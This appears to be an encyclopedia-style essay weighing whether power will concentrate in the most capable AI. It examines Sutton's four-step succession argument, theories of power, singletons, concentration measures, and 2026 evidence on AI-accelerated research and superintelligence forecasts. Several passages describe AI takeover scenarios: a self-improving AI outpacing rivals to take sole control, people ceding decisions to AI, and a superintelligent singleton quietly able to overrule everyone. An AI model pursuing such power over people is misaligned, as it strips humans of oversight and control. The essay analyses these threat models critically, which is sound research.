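# Whether power concentrates in the most capable AI agents or stays distributed

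## What does the claim say, and what would count as power concentrating?

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about who will hold power once machines outdo people at most mental work. Some think that resources and control flow to whatever is most intelligent, so they expect advanced AI systems, or a single one, to end up with most of both. Others expect power to be shared among many AI systems, companies and governments, or to concentrate in the people who own the machines. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts such forecasts by their assumptions, describes how the outcome would affect what is worth getting right beforehand. If one AI system came to control everything, its values might be the only thing that mattered, whereas institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile, including for humans, could matter more if many systems shared control.

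Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has given the view that power follows intelligence a very compact form. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, asked him about succession to AI, and Sutton replied with an argument in four steps:

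1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.
4. Over time, inevitably, "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

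Sutton concluded that the world will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He called the four steps clear and sure to happen, but acknowledged that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted the four steps and the conclusion, adding only that succession covers a wide range of possible futures.

Sutton did not explain how the steps fit together, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. The first step rules out a body with authority over everyone, which could forbid the research. The next two steps lead to superintelligent machines. In a lecture in Singapore, Sutton said these were several decades away, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The first three steps do not establish that the machines will hold power, since superintelligent machines could exist without owning anything or commanding anyone. The claim of "succession" therefore depends almost entirely on the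 fourth step.

Sutton's definition of intelligence can make that step look truer than it is. Earlier in the interview he endorsed a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, then a more intelligent agent has, by definition, more of one ingredient of power. But money, land, weapons, legal standing and allies also help an agent achieve its goals, and none of them is computational. The fourth step is therefore a prediction that a large enough advantage in the computational part will in time bring the other parts with it. *Paths to singleton* includes nearly the same proposition (the more intelligent an agent, the more power it can exert) in a list of background assumptions that it does not defend.

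### Two readings of the fourth step

The phrase "the most intelligent things around" can be read in two ways. On the class reading, power passes from humans to AIs as a group, however many there are. On the single-leader reading, power concentrates in the most capable AI, and the other AIs lose out along with humans.

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the class reading, which treats AI systems as a group. He discusses Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect the machines to take control. As Russell reconstructs the reasoning, human power over the world comes from human intelligence, so systems more intelligent than humans would be more powerful than humans. This argument compares two groups and implies nothing about how power is distributed within the more powerful one. Humans dominate the other animals, but the most intelligent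 human does not dominate the rest of humanity.

Suppose AIs as a class come to own 90 per cent of the world's wealth, up from nothing, and a hundred AIs hold it in equal parts. The class reading would then be true, but the single-leader reading would be false, because the richest AI would own only 0.9 per cent. If one AI owned 90 per cent by itself, both readings would be true, because AIs as a class would own at least that much. The single-leader reading is therefore the stronger claim, and it needs two premises that Sutton's argument does not contain: that the gap between the best AI and the next best stays open or widens, and that the leader can use it to hold the others down.

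Sutton probably does not intend the single-leader reading. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton suggested that AIs might become our "successors". When Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to thinking of intelligence in terms of dominance, Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he called for "decentralized cooperation" among people and AIs. These remarks describe what he wants, which may differ from what he predicts. Still, he has named no single winner, and his conclusion leaves room for augmented humans as well as machines among the successors.

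### Power to and power over

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the resistance of others, whether it rests on money, force, office or persuasion. This definition combines power over others with power to do something, which philosophers often treat separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power over to the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl. Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Power to goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. Hannah Arendt also understood power as power to, although she tied it to people acting together. Some philosophers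 treat power over as one kind of power to, while others hold that the word has two meanings. Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), is closer to the first view and argues that both phrases describe the same social facts and pick out two aspects of a single concept.

An AI that can design a new drug has the power to do something nobody could do before. It has power over someone only if it can also get them to do what they would rather not, such as making a reluctant hospital use the drug. Greater intelligence almost automatically brings the power to do new things, at least in fields where thinking is the bottleneck. Sutton's conclusion about succession also requires power over humans, because humans who could overrule the machines whenever they liked would not have been succeeded.

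In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann makes a related distinction between distributive power, which some people exercise over others, and collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Most real relations involve both. Workers and employers, for example, quarrel over wages but need each other to earn anything. Mann's account of modern science counts against the fourth step. He says science has enormously increased humanity's collective power while holding "very little distributive power" of its own. Scientists seldom try to make others obey them. They worked out how to release nuclear energy, but the holders of economic, political and military power decided what to do with it. If AI turned out to resemble science in this respect, superintelligence could transform the world while leaving existing rulers in place.

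A defender of Sutton can answer that science is a body of knowledge, while an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using software or making deals. Unlike a theorem, an agent with its own goals has a reason to want money and allies. The strength of this answer depends on whether AI agents pursue their own goals or only those of whoever runs them.

The word "gain" is also ambiguous, because collective power can grow. Mann points out that the world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010 while average lifespan doubled, so the twentieth century was far from a contest over a fixed amount of power. If an economy of 100 units, all held by humans, grows to 1,000 units, with humans holding 200 and AIs 800, humans have twice as much as before but only a fifth of the total. Someone who cares about what people have the power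 to do may see this as an improvement, but someone who worries about who could overrule whom will focus on the 800 units that AIs hold.

### Four sources of power

Mann argues that human societies form around four partly independent sources of power. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and belongs to whoever can satisfy it, such as a church or a political movement. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, summarises Mann's military power as organised physical violence and his political power as the regulation of a territory, above all through rules and courts. Mann separates these two, though many theorists treat the military as part of the state, partly because most states in history have failed to control all the armed forces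 on their own territory and generals have overthrown the politicians they officially served.

An AI agent might draw on any of the four sources of power. It could persuade people, earn money, direct weapons, or write government rules that others must follow. There is no reason to expect it to be equally strong in all of them. For example, a trading program that made a fortune might still lack soldiers or political support.

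Power in one form can turn into power in another. Domhoff's examples are economic power becoming political power, religious power generating military power, and armies conquering states. No form of power is the source of all the others, though one or two usually dominate in a given society at a given time. A narrow advantage can therefore be worth worrying about, since an AI that was strong only in business could try to use its money to gain other forms of power. However, conversion takes time, and other people have to go along with it.

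### One holder or many, machines or people

Capability means how well an AI system performs cognitive tasks. It is a better word than "intelligence" for discussing measured results, because tests record performance on tasks and people disagree about how to define intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described a precursor to superintelligence, the "ultraintelligent machine", which can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". An outcome is unipolar if one actor shapes the future, and multipolar if several actors do.

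The extreme unipolar case is called a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

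The concept is otherwise broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It may contain many different independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but his forecast covers any of these forms, not just an all-powerful AI.

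If humans created a singleton, the first step of Sutton's argument would also fail. The singleton would be the authority that he says humanity lacks, and it could decide to stop at human-level AI.

Forecasts differ on whether power will end up with one holder or many, and on whether the holders will be AIs or humans. Each combination has a well-known proponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that an AI able to improve itself could outpace every rival and take control alone. The economist Robin Hanson has described a crowded economy of competing digital minds, most of them emulations of human brains. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, warns that a small group of people could seize a country using AI systems loyal only to them. He presents this as a danger to guard against, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.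 The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that people and institutions can keep under control as it spreads.

| | One holder | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs** | A single AI controls everything that matters (Yudkowsky) | Many digital minds trade, compete and own most resources (Hanson) |
| **Humans** | A ruler or small group governs through obedient AI systems (Davidson, as a warning) | Firms, states and citizens all use AI, and none dominates (Narayanan and Kapoor) |

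Sutton belongs mainly in the upper row, though his augmented humans place him partly in the lower one, and his four steps do not determine his column. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis belongs in the left-hand column but could fit either row. Real outcomes could also fall between the cells. Three or four giant AI developers would be more than one holder but too few for a competitive market. And if a president signs whatever an AI adviser drafts, it is hard to tell which row the country is in.

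A forecast also needs a date, because two forecasters who classify the same world differently may only be thinking of different decades. *Paths to singleton* describes the present world as a multipolar arrangement that may be unstable, and models it as a set of agents that each try to increase their power as fast as they can. Under this model, a singleton might be impossible or take too many resources for anyone to build, or it might be so easy to build that one arises unintentionally. The third possibility is that it is feasible only with an extraordinary effort, in which case an agent with enough foresight might make that effort, or devote large resources to stopping somebody else from doing so.

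### Measuring concentration

Where one can count shares, economists have a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One writes each holder's share as a fraction, squares it and adds up the squares. If s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ are the shares of n holders, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If five holders have equal shares of 0.2, their squared shares sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If one holder has 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, double the score for the same number of holders. A sole owner scores 1, and n equal holders score 1/n, the lowest possible score for n holders.

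The score H is the chance that two randomly chosen units of the resource belong to the same holder. Its inverse is the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, so the market with the 60 per cent leader is as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms. One could calculate H for the computing power that AI developers own, for their revenue, or for the money that AI agents earn in a simulated market.

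Even for countable things, the index doesn't show whether one holder outweighs all the others combined. The holder with 60 per cent does, but two holders with 44 per cent each and a third with 12 per cent also score about 0.40, and in that case any two can together outweigh the third. Anyone asking whether a leader could impose its will on everybody else needs to know the leader's own share as well as the index.

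The index also depends on what counts as one holder. Suppose the leader with 60 per cent is a company that runs sixty AI agents, each in charge of 1 per cent. H is 0.40 if the company counts as one holder but about 0.05 if each agent counts separately, though nothing else has changed. In the interview with Patel, Sutton wondered whether an AI that obtains more computing power should enlarge itself or send off copies to learn other things and report back. He was unsure whether a copy could always be merged back into the original. *Paths to singleton* treats agents with the same goals as a single agent by assumption. That seems right for copies that act together but doubtful for copies that have diverged.

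No such number exists for power in general. An index of shares needs a common unit, and Mann's four sources of power do not have one. Domhoff compares power to energy, which also takes many forms, none of them primary. But physicists can convert heat into motion at a known rate, while nobody knows the rate at which money turns into votes or votes into soldiers' obedience. One could weight the four sources and add them up, but the result would mostly reflect the choice of weights. There is also no fixed total to divide into shares, because collective power can grow through cooperation.

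The political theorist Iris Marion Young had a deeper objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She held that power is a relation between people that exists only in action, not something individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts. She also thought that power in modern industrial societies is widely dispersed rather than held in a few hands, even though domination is tight. Her objection does show that figures for wealth or computing power are evidence about power, not measurements of it. Taken at full strength, it would also make it senseless to ask whether power concentrates at all, which goes too far, since a dictator plainly has more say than a prisoner.

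The alternative to a single number is to look at who prevails in conflicts. Dahl did this for the main issues in city politics in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different groups won on different issues, so no one elite ruled the city. His critics replied that the powerful may win earlier, by keeping an issue off the agenda so that no open conflict occurs. A singleton would be hard to observe for the same reason. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might govern by enforcing a few background conditions and leaving everything else alone, so that the inhabitants would hardly notice it in daily life. Millions of people and AIs could still own property and trade, and an index of how concentrated their wealth is could be close to zero, even though one agency could overrule them all.

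## Why do researchers expect superintelligence?

The arrival of superintelligence is a forecast, though Sutton treats it as settled, and people expect it for different reasons. Some look at the physics of the brain and see no sign that evolution came near a limit. Others extend the measured growth in what AI systems can do. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a chain of improvement. Some observers expect AI to surpass humans in every field because it already outperforms every human in a few.

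One of these arguments can be wrong even if the others are right. Physics can show that superintelligence is possible, but not when it will arrive. Researchers can estimate a date by extrapolating a trend, though this doesn't explain why the trend should continue.

### The brain as a limit

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several advantages that computers have over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of that period ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. The owner of a digital mind could copy it exactly and pass on what one copy had learned to all the others, while each new human surgeon needs many years of training.

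In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether the method that first produces human-level AI could be improved to produce more intelligent systems. He called a method "extendible" if people can do this easily. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can use more data, more computing power or better algorithms. Having children is not, because parents can't get a cleverer child by doing more of the same. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not get past human-level intelligence, at least until somebody understood what they had copied.

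Bostrom's hardware figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A processor goes through a huge number of cycles for each word a language model produces, so a ten-millionfold advantage in clock speed doesn't make thought anywhere near ten million times faster. Faster thinking is also little use to a biologist waiting for cells to grow. The argument from copying is stronger, because developers already train a model once and run many instances at the same time. So far, those instances share only part of their knowledge. They all have what they learned in training, but what one instance learns during a job usually doesn't reach the others unless someone records it or trains on it.

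Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in some tasks, chance leaves little room for greater intelligence to improve results. Chess is different, because more calculation keeps winning more games, and machines now far surpass humans at it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams and use simple tools. This is a good reason not to expect superhuman results everywhere, but it is a weaker argument against superintelligence in science and engineering, where nobody has shown that human designs are close to the best possible.

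### Extending the trends

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from trends by multiplying several growth rates. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together these are equivalent to a 13.5-fold annual increase in raw computation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, informally estimates that improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use, add another factor of three. That makes about 40, which the paper rounds down to "more than 30x". These figures are uncertain. For training computation alone, the 90 per cent confidence interval for 2022–2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

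Human research effort, by contrast, grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper therefore predicts that the pace of research will jump once AI's contribution rivals the human one. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. Even though both growth rates stay constant, the total rises from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and about 1,112 after three.

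The argument's weak point is its assumption that human and AI effort are interchangeable. If AI systems can do only some kinds of research work, the extra thousand units of effort go only to that work, and the rest of the research proceeds at the old speed.

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measure of what the systems can actually do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each agent about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

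p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only two. The eight hours are human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

METR estimates that the 50 per cent horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. But METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Finding the point where an agent fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR was running out of tasks that the best agents failed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports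 that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older models.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not mean steady growth in ability, and some of the earlier gains required little improvement. However, the horizon kept growing after the best agents passed 30 minutes, where further gains were harder.

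On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

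Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that benchmark trends are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the selection of tasks, since a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark and real work is messier. His data do not show that progress has stopped, and they include little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. But they do make it risky to predict when a profession will be automated from the length of the tasks that AI can complete in software tests.

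The research group Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks, so the index depends less on any one set of tasks. The best published score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026, with gains of about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. This growth is rapid and fairly steady, but neither the index nor METR's scale has a mark at which superintelligence begins. An agent that completed half of all month-long programming tasks might still be worse than a good lawyer at law.

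### Good's chain of improvement

Good published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has two premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

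The argument's first premise assumes that a superhuman machine will arrive, so the argument cannot show that one will. Its account of what happens next also has gaps. A machine could beat every human engineer and still be unable to improve on its own design. Besides ideas, it would need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and somebody would have to let it use them. Total progress would also be limited if the improvements shrank too quickly. If one redesign adds 10 per cent to a machine's ability, the next 5 per cent, and each one after that half as much as the last, the total gain is only a little over 20 per cent, however many redesigns follow.

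Later writers argued that the process could start with less capable AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the "Singularity Hypothesis", the idea that human-level AI leads to rapid improvements that end far beyond human capabilities. The mechanism most people have in mind is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This loop could begin before AI matches humans at everything, as long as AI is good at AI research. If this version is right, progress should speed up as AI systems do more of the research, and researchers can already check whether it does.

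The best test so far of whether AI speeds up AI development took place inside Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Applied to the extra 0.9, that share means AI contributed about 0.7 and everything else 0.2.

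Anthropic's own estimates were lower. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of research. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the card's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The confidence interval covers all three numbers, so they conflict less than the headlines about a doubling suggest. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

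Outsiders cannot settle how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how large the speed-up was.

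METR cautions that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also notes that automating more of the research could increase the pace further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model guessed in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 suggests that saving researchers a lot of time need not speed up a whole laboratory in proportion.

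Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires the pace of progress to keep rising. If Anthropic continued at twice its old pace, its progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

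The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the chain could continue for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that this claim needs much stronger evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom supplied. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. Computer chips kept improving for decades, but each doubling needed far more researchers than the one before. A process with many stages also moves only as fast as its slowest stage, and physical resources run out.

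An optimist about the loop can reply that earlier fields had to recruit and train human researchers, while a laboratory that improves its AI gets more research effort from every advance. METR reported no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, which is a short period in this dispute. It had also changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Thorstad's objection is strongest against an intelligence explosion that continues to extremely high levels of ability, and much weaker against AI that gets somewhat beyond the best humans in most fields.

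### From single fields to all fields

Machines have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but those programs could only play chess, so their victories were little evidence about other fields. A general-purpose model that does what no specialist has managed is better evidence, and one did this in mathematics in November 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Several kernels have been written independently,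 so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

Mathematicians checked the code within days of the first press reports, which had called the proof unverified. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof on 21 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, then shortened the code to about 76,000 lines, and this version passed checks by six kernels on 26 November.

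The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

Alpöge also did part of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge describes steering the project towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. So the proof shows superhuman performance in carrying out an idea, but less clearly in choosing which idea to pursue.

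In a comment on the result that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says one could earlier suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The extension to AI research is doubtful. Some of that research produces a score within hours, but it also includes designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful.

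"Superintelligence is arriving," Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November, in a statement that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's reasoning. In his view, when models began solving the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition in December 2024, they were already handling harder thinking than most jobs require. They lacked practical knowledge and context, and two years of work on that made them good at programming, cybersecurity and long tasks. He believes that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" are what now separate them from greatly surpassing humans in every field.

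This treats intelligence as a single quantity and hard mathematics as the task that needs the most of it. If so, a system that proved the Riemann Hypothesis should have been able to design a useful evaluation easily, though METR may have tested weaker models than the one Alpöge used. "Experimentation" is also a large task to leave for last, since it is much of the work in biology. Wang still rejected a "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who call superintelligence inevitable. He disagrees with Sutton on this, though they agree about what is technically possible.

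The statement did not persuade everyone. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams's report on it, saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger was the people who control the software.

### A dead end, or a slow road?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to understand that world or plan actions in it. He wants AI to learn models of the world from video and other sensory data. The achievements of 2026 show that language models could go much further than many sceptics had expected, but most were in mathematics and software, so they are weak evidence of how well such models could control a robot in an unfamiliar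 kitchen.

Sutton calls language models a dead end but still expects superintelligence. He told Patel that these models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal of their own in the world, whereas an animal acts and learns from what happens. His argument is about which method will lead to superintelligence, so someone who accepts it should favor a different method and perhaps expect a later date, but has no reason to drop the prediction.

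Modern models also no longer learn only by imitation. Newsroom America attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, the method Sutton helped to found. It works well where a computer can check the answer and badly where success is ill-defined or takes years to show, as in choosing a new line of research. Sutton wants models to learn from experience over a working life, which they still do not do.

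Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's effects will take time. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Developers likewise have to turn a new AI method into a product and find users, and organisations have to adapt to it. In risky fields, safety rules slow this process further. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

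The comparison fits hospitals and courts better than AI laboratories. A company that builds a model can use it the same day without having to persuade many outsiders, and METR found a marked effect on Anthropic's research within about a year. Superintelligence could therefore appear in a few laboratories while most of the economy is still adapting to earlier systems.

### The spread of forecasts

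Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they answer different questions. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 published AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was a 50 per cent chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. For the question of when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50 per cent date was 2116. A machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job, so the 69-year gap means these forecasts cannot be very precise.

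The group's 2022 survey addressed superintelligence more directly than either of these questions, asking how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions once human-level AI existed. The median respondent put the chance at about 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. Most researchers surveyed therefore expected superintelligence to follow eventually, but not suddenly.

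In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, was about 20%. AI experts put it at nearly 50%.

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when a developer will announce a single system that passes several tests, including robotics tasks and a two-hour conversation with hostile judges. Their median forecast was 2032 in January 2024, as Bales and colleagues note, and mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 it was back at 2032, despite the progress in between.

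The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is at the early end of forecasts for superintelligence. In its scenario, AI systems match the best programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI 2027* presents this as one plausible course of events, and several of its authors expected later dates. Mowshowitz calculates that METR's finding at Anthropic puts research automation several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam's workplace figures from OpenAI lag behind the scenario. The two measure different things, so a laboratory's research could speed up as the scenario predicts while its agents still struggle with long tasks on their own.

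Some recent forecasts have greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. Both errors concern work with results that a computer can score or check. AI has advanced fastest at such work, so the errors justify earlier dates for it more than for other things people do.

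## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Sutton's fourth step is that power will follow superintelligence if it arrives. The best-known argument for this compares humans with gorillas. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but the survival of gorillas now depends mostly on what people do with their forests. Bostrom makes the comparison in *Superintelligence*, and Russell calls the human version of this predicament the gorilla problem. Both attribute our power over gorillas to intelligence, so they think something much more intelligent than humans could have similar power over us.

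Intelligence is more general than strength. A good general problem-solver can treat its lack of power as a problem to solve, and it doesn't have to start with the skills that power requires as long as it can acquire them. If it needs money, it can learn to trade, and if it needs allies, it can study what they want.

People might hand over power to AI systems without a struggle. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) starts from the possibility that human driving will become rare because machines drive better. If AI systems became much better than people at making decisions in general, managers and officials would have reason to let them make most of the important ones. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that people already own software far better than them at particular tasks, and it has not disempowered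 them. For example, drivers who use a navigation system to pick the route still decide where to go.

### Patel's objection

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps in their interview, but in his May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he is much more doubtful about the link between intelligence and power. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he had answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel saw that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence means power, the most intelligent agents have the most power by definition.

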